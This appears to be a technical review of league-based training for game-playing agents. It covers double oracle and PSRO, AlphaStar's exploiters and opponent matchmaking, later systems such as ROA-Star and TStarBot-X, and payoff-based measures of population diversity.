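Even when the double oracle method runs perfectly, its guarantee covers only the final mixture of strategies. In rock, paper, scissors, that mixture has zero exploitability, but each of the three strategies loses every game to the right reply. To benefit from the guarantee, a user has to draw a strategy at random from the mixture before each game and hide the choice from the opponent. DeepMind used AlphaStar's main agents without mixing in the rest of the league.

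A single agent can be as robust as a mixture of agents if it randomises its own moves, for example by playing each move in rock, paper, scissors with probability one third. But training against a fixed mixture gives an agent no reason to randomise, because some deterministic strategy always does at least as well. Always playing rock is a best response to the equilibrium mixture, even though an opponent can beat it every time by playing paper.

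PFSP can do better, because its weights change as the agent learns. Suppose a league contains frozen rock, paper and scissors players, and the main agent starts to favour rock. It loses more often to the paper player, so the coordinator schedules more games against paper, and training pushes the agent away from rock. With small updates and an accurate payoff table, the agent settles on playing each move a third of the time. If p = 2 and the agent jumped to the best response at every update, it would cycle forever.

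Training against an equilibrium mixture can also leave new policies with weaknesses. Suppose most of a population can stop a cannon rush, so the equilibrium gives the rush no weight. A policy trained against that mixture never faces the rush and may not learn to defend against it. The mixture stays safe as long as the older members have enough weight, but the new policy may be vulnerable on its own. Lanctot and colleagues recognised that double oracle responses may not generalise to parts of a game that no equilibrium strategy reaches, so they gave every policy in the population a minimum probability of being drawn as an opponent. Training then focuses less on the equilibrium but produces policies that cope with a wider range of opponents.

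### Getting worse before getting better

The double oracle proof describes the method's final result, but nobody runs the method to the end in a large game. McAleer and colleagues show that stopping early can leave a player worse off than at the start. In their example with three strategies, the second beats the first by 1 point, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third tie. Both players begin with only the first.

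| Round | Double oracle mixture | Exploitability | Anytime mixture | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 2 | First | 2 |
| 2 | Second | 4 | Two thirds first, one third second | 4/3 |
| 3 | Third | 0 | Third | 0 |

Exploitability here is the sum of the gains available against each player. In round 2 the restricted game contains only the first two strategies, so the second looks unbeatable and gets all the weight. In the full game, the second strategy loses to the third by more than the first loses to the second. In a larger version with nine strategies, exploitability rose in every round except the last.

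The anytime version chooses each player's mixture assuming the opponent can use any strategy in the full game, including those outside the population. In round 2 it mixes the two strategies it has so that neither the second nor the third strategy earns more than 2/3 against it. Enlarging the population only adds options, so the exploitability of the best available mixture never rises.

This guarantee depends on exact best responses, too. In the learned version, anytime PSRO, one opponent trains continuously against the mixture while the mixture's weights adjust to that opponent. McAleer and colleagues say this version lacks the exact method's guarantees, but in their experiments it rarely became more exploitable. In a simple game with continuous actions, ordinary PSRO took about 5 million episodes to become less exploitable than a randomly initialised policy, while anytime PSRO was less exploitable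 than ordinary PSRO throughout.

A main exploiter also tests its target with strategies from outside the population, but the league uses the result more slowly because a main agent trains only against frozen copies. The league's rules don't prevent a main agent from becoming more exploitable between one copy and the next, and DeepMind's run did not end at a proven equilibrium.

### Beyond two players with opposed interests

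In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is safe whatever the opponent does. This is not true of all games. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, but a driver trained on one convention will crash into a driver trained on the other. In general, an equilibrium guarantees only that nobody gains by deviating alone. A player who deviates anyway can still hurt the others, and with three or more players, two who deviate together may both gain.

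PSRO can still run on such games, but it loses its main guarantee, as *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) makes clear. Lanctot and colleagues warn that double oracle responses will overfit to one particular equilibrium, as the driver did to one side of the road. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) aims instead for a correlated equilibrium, in which the players follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, that none of them gains by disobeying. This suits cooperation between players who can see the signal, but it does not guarantee that a player is safe against every opponent.

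Even in games between teams with completely opposed interests, a team whose members learn separately can get stuck with strategies that no member gains by changing alone, although all of them would gain by changing together. *Fictitious Cross-Play* (2023) calls this a local equilibrium and trains a separate population of counter-policies to help teams escape it. AlphaStar avoided the problem because a single policy controlled all of a player's units.

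### Why middling players need the most opponents

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, widest at middling skill, where many styles of play counter one another, and narrower again towards the best strategies. If a game had equally many cycles at every level of skill, a league would need to keep growing just to stop its agents from going in circles.

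In a game with weak versions of rock, paper and scissors and one strong strategy that beats all three, a learner that only has to beat its latest copy can cycle through the weak strategies forever. If it instead has to beat every member of a population containing all three, it can succeed only with the strong strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games that divide into layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy below it. If each new strategy beats the whole population, the population is guaranteed to move up through the layers as long as it is at least as large as the largest layer it still has to pass through.

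Real games don't have such neat layers, so the paper also defines looser groups. It takes the strategies used in the equilibrium of the full game as the first group, removes them, solves what remains to get the second, and so on. Each group at least breaks even against any later one when both play their best mixtures. If a population contains a whole group, a new strategy that beats every member must belong to a better group. In practice nobody knows how large these groups are, because finding out would require searching the entire game.

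On this account, exploiters are useful because they add styles of play that are missing at the main agents' current skill level. Imitating human players also helps because it starts the agents at a higher skill level, where there should be fewer styles to cover.

The paper's theorem proves only that very long cycles exist, although the abstract claims a proof of the spinning-top shape for a wide class of games. The proof uses strategies that identify themselves to each other through their early moves, then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. If each player can send n bits of information before the game is decided, 2<sup>n</sup> strategies can have any pattern of wins and losses among them, including one enormous cycle. Go allows at least 1,000 bits and a ten-minute game of StarCraft at least 36,000. No sensible player would use such strategies, and the theorem doesn't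 show that cycles become rarer near the top. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that the theorem does not prove the spinning-top hypothesis, and they turn to measurements.

For small board games, including Connect Four and Go on a 3 × 3 board, they built about 1,000 players per game from standard search programs of varying strength, some of which tried to lose. The groups were largest at middling strength, as the hypothesis predicts. They then simulated training by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through the same strategies, while those above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost all the experiments. In Blotto, a game from the theoretical literature in which players divide their forces among several fields, the pattern didn't hold, and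 the groups kept growing with skill.

The payoffs from AlphaStar's league showed the same shape, but Czarnecki and colleagues caution that this partly reflects how the league was trained. The earliest players look as if they were trying to lose because later players trained to beat them, while they were not trained further in response. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) also found the most cyclic play in the middle of AlphaStar's training, but it analysed the same league, so it does not independently confirm the result. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) provides better support because it found a spinning top in a different game, using more than one measure of cycles and strength.

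The board-game samples suggest that strong all-round players rarely form cycles with each other. But the samples contain no players trained to beat one particular opponent, so they don't rule out a strong player losing to a narrow exploit that none of the sampled programs would play.

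## Experiments that add, remove or redesign exploiters

Comparing leagues trained with and without exploiters is the most direct way to measure what exploiters contribute. Vinyals and colleagues did this on a small scale for AlphaStar and found that both kinds of exploiter helped. Later teams assumed exploiters were useful and tried to build better ones.

### Adding exploiters one kind at a time

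The AlphaStar experiments used only Protoss against Protoss on one map and ran for 10<sup>10</sup> training steps, about 5% of the number each learner took in the full run. The first league had only main agents, which split their games evenly between self-play and PFSP. The second added main exploiters, and the third also added league exploiters.

| League | Elo rating of the main agents | Relative population performance of the whole league |
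|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

On this Elo scale, a program that never acts scores zero and the game's built-in "elite" program scores 603. The exploiters added 284 points in total. A lead of that size means winning about 67% of games by the paper's formula for ratings within the league, or 76% by the paper's approximation to that formula.

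Relative population performance (RPP) compares two whole leagues. Suppose each side may pick any player from its own league before a game, and both choose their mixtures as well as possible. RPP is the win rate that results. If P<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that player i of league A beats player j of league B, then

$$\text{RPP}(A,B) = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, P_{ij}\, q_j$$

where p and q are the equilibrium mixtures for A and B. Here is a small example with invented numbers, showing how often A's players win:

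| | B's all-rounder | B's rush player |
|---|---|---|
| A's greedy player | 60% | 10% |
| A's cautious player | 40% | 70% |

In equilibrium, A picks its greedy player 37.5% of the time, B picks its rush player 25% of the time, and A wins 47.5% of games. Without the cautious player, A would win only 10%, because B would rush every time. Without the rush player, A would win 60%, and the serious weakness in its greedy player would go unnoticed. RPP therefore counts only the weaknesses that players in the two leagues can exploit.

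The 6%, 35% and 62% are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't identify the league used for comparison. It can't be one of these three, since a league scores 50% against itself. Because RPP includes games won by exploiters, part of the rise could come from exploiters that beat the other league's players, without any improvement in the main agents. The Elo ratings are better evidence of whether the main agents improved because they cover only those agents.

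### The test opponents and the computing power

The opponents used for the Elo ratings were the first 20 Protoss league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, 17 agents with hand-picked strategies, and the first 20 "main" Protoss players, which could mean main agents or main exploiters. Including the league exploiters probably favours the third league a little, because its main agents had practised against league exploiters that learn by the same rules and may well find the same tricks. The paper gives only a combined rating, not separate results for each group, so readers cannot tell whether the gain held up against unfamiliar opponents.

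A bigger problem is that the leagues may have used different amounts of computing power. In the full run, every learner had its own hardware. If the small experiments worked the same way, the league with all three types used several times as much computing power as the league of main agents alone. Vinyals and colleagues don't report whether they held the total equal. The result still shows that exploiters can improve a main agent, but anyone with a fixed budget also needs to know whether the main agent would have gained just as much from training alone for several times as long. The later StarCraft experiments don't answer this, because they compare different kinds of exploiter and don't include a run without exploiters.

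Each rating rests on 11,000 full games, so it is precise for the agent that played them. But the paper gives only one rating per league and doesn't report how much it would vary if the whole training were repeated. Some of the other results suggest caution about single runs. For example, doubling the agent's limit on actions per minute, which one would expect to help, lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,411. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agent may have learned to control units precisely instead of learning varied strategies. That may be right, but if the drop reflects variation between runs, that variation could be nearly as large as the gain from adding league exploiters.

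On the other hand, the training was short, so the exploiters may have added few opponents. If they kept the time limits of the full run, a main exploiter that never passed its 70% test would have contributed only two frozen copies in 10<sup>10</sup> steps, and a league exploiter five. A gain of 284 points from so few opponents is impressive, and a longer experiment might have shown a larger one.

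### Matchmaking and human data

The same setting was used to compare ways of choosing opponents, this time with main agents only.

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions, averaged over training |
|---|---|---|
| FSP | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

PFSP beat FSP by 130 points and forgot no more than FSP did, which supports the idea that games against easy opponents are mostly wasted. However, these leagues contained no exploiters, so the experiment didn't test what AlphaStar's designers most wanted PFSP to do, which was to concentrate on rare and dangerous specialists.

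Human data mattered more than either kind of exploiter. The imitation network alone had a rating of 936, and reinforcement learning from that starting point reached only 1,020. The penalty for drifting away from human choices raised this to 1,400, a gain of 380 points, which was more than both kinds of exploiter provided together. The strategy summaries z then raised it to 1,540.

### Held-out strategies and cycles

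Vinyals and colleagues tested whether the full league had learned to handle strategies from outside it. They played its main agents against the 17 agents they had trained, in a league without exploiters, to each follow one hand-picked human strategy, such as a cannon rush. A strategy counted as beaten if the main agents won more than 80 of 160 games against it, and the share of strategies beaten rose steadily during training.

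This is useful evidence because the league never trained against these 17 opponents. But there was no comparison league without exploiters, so the improvement could also have come from self-play and PFSP. The pass mark was also low, since a main agent could lose 79 of 160 games to the same cannon rush and still pass. A human opponent who knew about that weakness could win nearly half their games with the rush. And because all 17 strategies came from human games, the test could not reveal weaknesses to strategies that no human would attempt.

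The league contained about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors triples with at least one exploiter and about 200 with main agents only, but it also had more exploiters than main agents. Of its almost 900 players, roughly 260 were copies of main agents. By that estimate, about 1 in 40 of the possible triples with an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with about 1 in 15,000 of those with main agents only. The larger number of exploiters therefore does not explain the difference. One would expect such a difference, because main agents never reset and their later copies keep what the earlier ones learned, while exploiters specialise and start over.

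### Why exploiters win less often as training goes on

In the full AlphaStar run, the main exploiters performed worse as training continued. Vinyals and colleagues took this decline, together with the results against the 17 held-out strategies, as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Exploiters should win less often when the main agents have fewer weaknesses.

Huang and colleagues at Tencent saw the same pattern in their own version of AlphaStar but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the exploiters were losing their ability to find weaknesses. A strong main agent punishes most deviations from good play, so an exploiter searching the whole space of strategies without guidance may run out of time before it finds one that works. Han and colleagues, also at Tencent, had already concluded from DeepMind's published results that the computing power used for main exploiters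 should go to something else, because they could rarely catch up with the main agents.

A falling win rate is consistent with all of these accounts, because failing to find a weakness is little evidence that the policy has none. DeepMind's evidence is also less direct because the decline appeared in a tournament among all the players in the league. If later exploiters became more specialised in beating main agents, they could do worse in that tournament and still be just as effective against main agents.

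The Tencent evidence has a different weakness, which is that the exploiters had little time to train. Huang and colleagues gave each main exploiter at most 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> steps before a reset, a tenth of AlphaStar's limit. Their copy of AlphaStar trained for 10 days at about 11,000 steps per second, so each learner took roughly as many steps as AlphaStar's did in its first two days. Exploiters with so little training would fall behind even if the method worked well at full scale. For Han and colleagues, a single round of exploiter training with AlphaStar's limits would have taken more than 10 days. With shorter rounds, their exploiters were too weak to catch the main agent, and the gap widened as training went on.

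One result favours the search explanation, at least for Tencent's copy. After 10 days, its main agent won only 1% of games against the opponent it did worst against in two leagues, its own and that of Huang and colleagues' new system. So it still had at least one severe weakness while its own exploiters were becoming less effective. This result doesn't show whether the same was true of the original AlphaStar after 44 days, but Huang and colleagues point to AlphaStar's losses to cannon rushes in games against people, which suggest that its exploiters had missed something too.

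### Giving exploiters a goal

Huang and colleagues' system, ROA-Star, keeps AlphaStar's league but assigns most exploiters a strategy to try. To get these strategies, the team grouped the build orders from about 121,000 human games between Protoss players and chose 193 summaries z that covered the main types. As in AlphaStar, the main agent sometimes trains to follow one of these summaries. ROA-Star also records how often the main agent wins with each one and how far its build order departs from the one it was supposed to follow.

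These records guide two new kinds of exploiter:

- An exploitative exploiter starts from the latest main agent and trains on one strategy from the 10% with which the main agent wins most often. It keeps that strategy until its next reset, so all its training goes into refining the details, such as how it controls units in battle.
- An explorative exploiter starts from the imitation network and trains on one strategy from the 15% that the main agent follows least accurately. These are plans that the main agent has hardly learned to play, so it has probably had little practice against them either.

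At each reset, an exploiter has a 50% chance of becoming explorative, a 30% chance of becoming exploitative, and a 20% chance of training without a goal, as in AlphaStar.

Rewarding an explorative exploiter for getting close to the target build order doesn't work well, because an agent can earn most of AlphaStar's edit-distance reward by making the common units and skipping the unusual building the plan depends on. ROA-Star instead rewards each correct item up to the first mistake and adds a training signal that pushes the agent towards the item it missed. The exploiter first learns to repeat the part of the plan it already knows, then learns the next step.

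Huang and colleagues tested this on six unusual build orders of up to 20 items. After 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> steps, agents trained with AlphaStar's reward never produced the last item correctly. Agents trained with the new method did so in 50% to 80% of the games in which they had produced every earlier item correctly. Their success rate for whole build orders would be lower, because they could also make mistakes earlier in the sequence.

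ROA-Star makes one other large change, unrelated to exploiters. Before league training, a separate network learns from human games to predict what the opponent has built out of sight, using only what the player can see. The agents receive its predictions as an extra input and earn a reward for scouting that makes the predictions more accurate. This matters for the comparison because a main agent can respond to a surprise attack only if it notices the attack in time.

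### ROA-Star against a copy of AlphaStar

Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and their copy of AlphaStar for 10 days each with equal computing power, then had every pair of saved players play each other 100 times.

| Measure | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's lowest win rate against any player in either league | 1% | 44% |
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
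| RPP against the other league | 0.216 | 0.784 |

The lowest win rate is the most informative of these, because the average of 70.2% hides an opponent that beats the agent 99 times out of 100. ROA-Star's main agent had no weakness of that size against any player in the two leagues, even though its own league contained a wider variety of exploiters. Huang and colleagues compared the units and technologies that the exploiters used. On a standard measure of diversity, ROA-Star's exploiters scored 0.229 and those from the copy of AlphaStar scored 0.002. Only the ROA-Star exploiters found plans such as building military facilities near the opponent's base.

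The two systems differed in both their exploiters and their opponent prediction, so the 10-day comparison cannot separate these effects. To separate them, Huang and colleagues ran five-day experiments, again with equal computing power, and measured each main agent's lowest win rate against the main agents from the other experiments.

| Version | Lowest win rate after five days |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 6% |
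| With exploiters that follow random strategies | 12% |
| With opponent prediction | 19% |
| With exploitative and explorative exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star (both changes) | 50% |

Giving exploiters any goal helped a little, and choosing the goals from the main agent's record helped more. In another run with explorative exploiters but no exploitative ones, the main agent's rating was between those two results, so both kinds of exploiter seem to contribute.

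The jump from 21% to 50% for the complete system probably exaggerates how well the two changes work together. If a group of agents can be ranked from best to worst, the best one wins at least half its games against every other agent, and the rest win less than half of theirs against it. ROA-Star was the strongest agent in the group and faced no equal opponent. The test also included no exploiters, so an agent with a low score may have had no narrow flaw and just been weaker overall than ROA-Star.

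Opponent prediction helped about as much as the new exploiters on this measure. In a separate test against four agents that each followed a fixed strategy, adding opponent prediction to the copy of AlphaStar raised the win rate from 22% to 52% against an attack with Stalkers, a mobile ground unit, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against the other three. This version still used AlphaStar's original exploiters. Some weaknesses that training seems to have missed may therefore involve strategies that the main agent met in training but doesn't recognise early enough to counter.

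Huang and colleagues also report that ROA-Star's league always contained exploiters evenly matched with the main agent, while those in the copy of AlphaStar fell behind. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an exploitative exploiter begins as a copy of the main agent and so wins about half its games before it has learned anything. The number of players in ROA-Star's full 50-day run is better evidence. Its main agent trained for 4.42 × 10<sup>10</sup> steps. A main exploiter that trained for as many steps and always reached its time limit would have produced about 110 players, and the actual number was 113. So even with goals, the main exploiters can rarely have beaten the main agent in more than 70% of games much before the time limit.

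### Different starting points

Han and colleagues tried another remedy in 2020 with TStarBot-X, which plays Zerg, another of StarCraft's three races. In their small copy of AlphaStar's league, every exploiter reset to the same imitation network, and the main agent had settled on one of two early attacks. They gave the exploiters different starting points to make the league more varied.

A "specific exploiter" resets to one of six specialized networks instead of the general imitation network. Each was made by retraining the imitation network on a selection of human games built around one unit or plan. One selection had games with Mutalisks, a flying unit, and another had worker rushes, in which a player attacks with the workers that normally gather resources. A specific exploiter can still discover new timings and tactics, but it is already committed to a kind of play that the other exploiters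 might never try.

Han and colleagues also changed when exploiters reset. If computing power is limited, an exploiter that returns to the imitation network after every reset may never catch back up with the main agent. They first let exploiters continue from whichever past exploiter did best against the main agent, but this filled the league with strong players that used much the same strategy, and disrupted the main agent's training. They then built an "adaptive evolutionary exploiter", which continues from a past exploiter only if that player wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent. If several qualify, it takes the one closest to 50%, and if none do, it returns to its original network. A player that wins more than 50% is already a threat that the main agent can train against as it is, and one that wins less than 20% probably isn't worth developing.

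| Exploiter | Win rate against the main agent | What the next exploiter does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | Leaves it alone |
| B | 48% | Continues from it |
| C | 40% | Leaves it for later |
| D | 10% | Leaves it alone |

To test the new exploiters, Han and colleagues trained two leagues for seven days each. In both, the main agent had 32 graphics processors for training and the exploiters shared 64. The copy of AlphaStar had four exploiters and the new league had eight, so each new exploiter had half as much hardware.

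Measured by RPP, the new league as a whole was only slightly better than the copy of AlphaStar, but its main agents were clearly better when compared without the exploiters. Han and colleagues explain that the individual exploiters were no stronger, partly because each had less hardware, but they used a much wider range of units, and this variety made the main agents more robust. If so, it makes sense to divide a fixed amount of hardware among more exploiters, even if each is somewhat weaker. However, RPP between main agents doesn't measure whether a specialist would beat them, because it only compares the two groups with each other.

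The largest improvement came from changing how the agents learned. AlphaStar's penalty for moving away from the imitation network holds an agent back if that network is weak, as Tencent's was. In the later stages of training, Tencent also penalised TStarBot-X's main agent for moving away from a copy of itself saved about 12 hours earlier, a reference that improves along with the agent. RPP then rose significantly for the whole league and for the main agents alone. Better exploiters are of limited use if the agent learns too slowly to fix the weaknesses they expose.

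Even the full AlphaStar league may have produced less variety than its size suggests. Han and colleagues counted the units in AlphaStar's published games against people and found that its agent relied on the same four units in every game where both sides played Zerg. They note that AlphaStar's training may have biased the sample, but they think the count probably shows how hard it is to keep a variety of strategies in one agent in that matchup.

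### Using the main agent's own estimates

An exploiter normally learns from the result of each game, which is slow because a single win or loss is the only feedback on hundreds of decisions. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) gives the exploiter feedback after every action. Many agents learn to estimate how much reward they can expect from each action in a given position. In a zero-sum game, a position that is bad for the main agent is good for its opponent. The exploiter trains against a frozen copy of the main agent, so the training program can look up the main agent's estimate after each move and reward the exploiter for lowering it.

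While the game is still going on, the exploiter's reward is

$$r = r_{\text{game}} - \alpha\,\gamma\,\max_{a} Q(s', a)$$

Here r<sub>game</sub> is the ordinary reward, s′ is the next position, and Q(s′, a) is the main agent's estimate of its own future reward if it takes action a there. The discount factor γ is just below 1, and α sets the estimate's weight. With α at 0.01, the exploiter earns about 0.06 extra if the main agent's best action has an estimated value of −6, and loses about 0.06 if that value is +6. The method then subtracts a constant so that the extra reward is never positive, because an exploiter could otherwise keep collecting it by prolonging a game instead of winning.

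The extra reward can mislead the exploiter because the main agent's estimates are least reliable where it has a weakness. If the main agent estimates that it is winning just before an attack it can't handle, the extra reward discourages the exploiter from reaching the position it should be looking for, and only the final result can correct this. Keeping α small lets the final result outweigh the main agent's estimates. Bairamian and colleagues used values from 0.005 to 0.1.

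Their experiments with simple games show that an exploiter can fail if it relies entirely on inaccurate estimates. In noughts and crosses, an exploiter that relied entirely on a perfect opponent's estimates learned as quickly as one that combined them with the game's result. In Connect Four, where the opponent looked only three moves ahead, the exploiter that relied entirely on its estimates got stuck at an average score of about −0.75, close to losing every game. The combined version still learned much faster than an ordinary exploiter. All the comparisons gave each method the same amount of time, because looking up the estimates takes extra computation.

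The method doesn't always beat a well-chosen reward. In an Atari boxing game, it learned faster than an exploiter rewarded only for winning, but more slowly than one rewarded for every punch it landed. But that game consists almost entirely of landing punches, and few games have such an obvious alternative to rewarding wins.

The largest test used For Honor, a commercial fighting game by Ubisoft, where several of the researchers worked. The league had one main agent and one main exploiter, with no league exploiters and no human data. An exploiter counted as successful when it won 85% of its duels against the frozen main agent. The new method produced 11 successful exploiters in 24 hours in each of three runs. Two methods with hand-designed rewards, one for landing hits and one for avoiding them, each produced nine in their best run, and the ordinary exploiter method produced fewer.

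In a longer, 100-hour test, the new method produced 16 successful exploiters and the ordinary one produced 13. If the longer run began like the shorter ones, the new method produced about one exploiter every two hours on the first day and one every 15 hours after that. Even with faster learning, winning evidently still became harder for exploiters as the main agent improved.

Bairamian and colleagues then took the best main agent trained with each kind of exploiter and had these agents play 1,000 duels against one another. Each figure is the win rate of the agent named in its row.

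| Main agent trained with | Against ordinary | Against minimax | Against defensive | Against aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exploiter | – | 19.7% | 66.9% | 24.4% |
| Minimax exploiter | 80.3% | – | 70.3% | 66.3% |
| Defensive exploiter | 33.1% | 29.7% | – | 20.9% |
| Aggressive exploiter | 75.6% | 33.8% | 79.1% | – |

The main agent trained with the minimax exploiter beat the other three, but each agent came from the best of several runs, so a typical run might show a smaller advantage. Bairamian and colleagues call this agent the most robust. Its wins show that it is stronger than the other three, but the researchers didn't train a new opponent against it to see how easily it could be exploited.

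The defensive exploiter's result suggests that the number of successful exploiters a league produces can be a misleading measure of the league's quality. In its best run, the defensive exploiter produced more successful exploiters than the ordinary exploiter did, but the main agent trained with it won only a third of its duels against the main agent trained with the ordinary exploiter. Some of those successful exploiters may have found the same weakness repeatedly, or weaknesses that hardly matter against other opponents.

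## Exploiters compared with other ways to make opponents diverse

An exploiter is rewarded for beating the current agent but not for differing from earlier exploiters, so several in a row may find the same way to win. Some researchers have tried to prevent this by rewarding new opponents for differing from those already in the population. They have mostly tested this in policy-space response oracles (PSRO), where each round adds a new policy. However, an opponent rewarded only for being different isn't trained to beat the agent.

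### How each approach can miss a weakness

A small game shows that a varied population can lack the most important strategy. In *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021) discuss a version of rock, paper, scissors with a fourth strategy, X, which earns 2/5 of a point against each of the other three. The table gives each row strategy's payoff.

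| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2/5 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2/5 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2/5 |
| X | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 |

Rock, paper and scissors play differently, and each beats a move that the other two don't. But X beats all three, so it beats every mixture of them. A population without X therefore has an exploitability of at least 2/5, however many of these mixtures it contains.

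An exploiter trained against an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors would find X, because X earns 2/5 on average while the other moves earn zero. If the main agent always played rock, the exploiter would choose paper, which earns a full point. Exploiters pursue the largest gain they can find, so they don't reveal smaller weaknesses until the main agent has fixed the larger ones.

This can also make successive exploiters learn the same strategy. Suppose a StarCraft agent loses 90% of its games to a cannon rush and 75% to an early air attack. An exploiter learns the rush, joins the league and resets. If the main agent still can't stop the rush, the next exploiter will probably learn it too, since it starts from the same imitation network and has the same reward. After five rounds the league may contain five exploiters that rush and none that attack by air, so the main agent gets no practice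 against aircraft.

The goal-directed exploiters that Huang and colleagues built for ROA-Star combine the two aims by training to win with an assigned strategy. The methods below include diversity in the training objective itself.

### Building on strengths

Balduzzi and colleagues measure diversity using the payoff table, in which each player in a population has a row of results against the others. The "gamescape" is the set of all weighted averages of these rows, so it contains every pattern of results that the population can produce by mixing its members. The gamescape is a triangle for rock, paper, scissors and a line for a transitive game. Adding a second copy of scissors doesn't change the triangle, so a method that enlarges the gamescape should avoid filling the population with duplicates.

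Their method, rectified Nash PSRO, uses a measure called effective diversity:

$$\text{ED} = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, \max(M_{ij}, 0)\, p_j$$

Here M<sub>ij</sub> is player i's payoff against player j, and p is the equilibrium mixture over the population. Only wins between players that the equilibrium uses count, so finding new ways to lose does not increase effective diversity. In ordinary rock, paper, scissors, each of the three winning pairs comes up in 1/9 of games, which gives an effective diversity of 1/3.

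To increase this diversity, rectified Nash trains a successor to each player in the equilibrium, using only opponents that the player already beats or ties with. This is almost the reverse of prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which concentrates on opponents that beat the learner. It is meant to let each player specialise while the rest of the population covers its weaknesses. In Blotto and a continuous version of it, Balduzzi and colleagues found that rectified Nash outperformed ordinary PSRO, and that both did far better than self-play. Training PSRO against a uniform mixture worked about as well as ordinary PSRO.

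Rectified Nash can fail in the game with X, though. Once the population contains rock, paper and scissors, rock's successor trains against rock and scissors in equal parts. Rock averages 1/2 against that pair and X averages only 2/5, so the successor is another rock. The same happens with paper and scissors, and the method stops without finding X. Ordinary PSRO finds X because it trains against all three moves at once. Effective diversity is also misleading here. Adding X makes the equilibrium X alone, so effective diversity falls from 1/3 to zero just as the population becomes unexploitable.

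Perez Nieves and colleagues also object that weak players may lead to stronger ones. They cite AlphaStar, where overcoming weaknesses mattered more than building on strengths. That makes sense for a league whose main agent plays alone, with no specialists to cover its weaknesses.

### Rewarding new results

Perez Nieves and colleagues instead measure diversity with a determinantal point process, a way of drawing random subsets in which similar items rarely appear together. Physicists first used it to model particles that repel each other. Here the items are players, and two players are similar if their payoff rows are similar. If two rows are identical, the process never draws both players. The diversity of a population is the average number of players drawn:

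$$\text{Div} = \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(I - (L + I)^{-1}\right), \qquad L = M M^{\top}$$

The matrix L records how similar each pair of payoff rows is, I is the identity matrix, and Tr sums the diagonal entries. Each independent way the players' results vary adds between 0 and 1 to the total. Perez Nieves and colleagues prove that increasing this total enlarges the gamescape. In tests on tens of games with strong cycles, they report lower exploitability than earlier PSRO methods in most games and no higher in the rest.

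*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) combines two measures. One of them, response diversity, is the distance from the new player's payoff row m to the nearest point in the existing gamescape:

$$\min_{\beta}\, \lVert M^{\top}\beta - m \rVert$$

where the weights β are non-negative and add up to 1. A player whose results match those of some mixture of existing players scores zero.

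Both measures can reward failure. Suppose the game with X also has a useless strategy that loses 1 point to every other strategy. The next table shows what happens when a population of rock, paper and scissors gains one more member. The last column gives the exploitability of the population's best mixture.

| New member | Effective diversity | Average number drawn | Response diversity of new member | Exploitability |
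|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 1.50 | – | 0.40 |
| Second rock | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0 | 0.40 |
| X | 0 | 2.15 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Useless strategy | 0.33 | 3.00 | 1.73 | 0.40 |

The two newer measures correctly score X higher than another rock, but they score the useless strategy even higher, because losing to everyone is a very unusual set of results. In training, the learner receives the diversity score on top of its ordinary reward for winning, so the outcome depends on the weight of the diversity score. With response diversity, a weight above about 1.35 would give the useless strategy a higher total reward than X.

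Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that a learner may lose on purpose for this reason. They suspect this is why the 2021 method switches on its payoff term only later in training.

Another limitation of payoff rows is that they cover only opponents already in the population. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player can use improved versions of rock, paper and scissors. Improved scissors beats ordinary scissors instead of tying with it, but is otherwise the same as ordinary scissors. That player's population so far contains ordinary scissors, improved rock and improved paper, and the known opponents play only rock and paper.

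Improved scissors does better than ordinary scissors only against an opponent who plays scissors, and the population has none. The two therefore get the same results against the population, and a payoff-based measure counts improved scissors as redundant. An even mixture of ordinary and improved rock scores higher on the measure because its results are new. But adding improved scissors would let the player guarantee an average of 1/3 of a point per game against any opponent, while adding the rock mixture leaves the guarantee at 1/5.

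### Rewarding new behaviour

The other measure in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* compares the new policy's behavior with that of the current equilibrium mixture, based on how often each one reaches a given situation and takes a given action there. A StarCraft agent that builds aircraft would therefore count as different from one that builds ground units, even if both won equally often. As Yao and colleagues point out, the comparison covers only the equilibrium mixture, not the whole population. A new policy could therefore score well by copying an old player that the equilibrium no longer uses.

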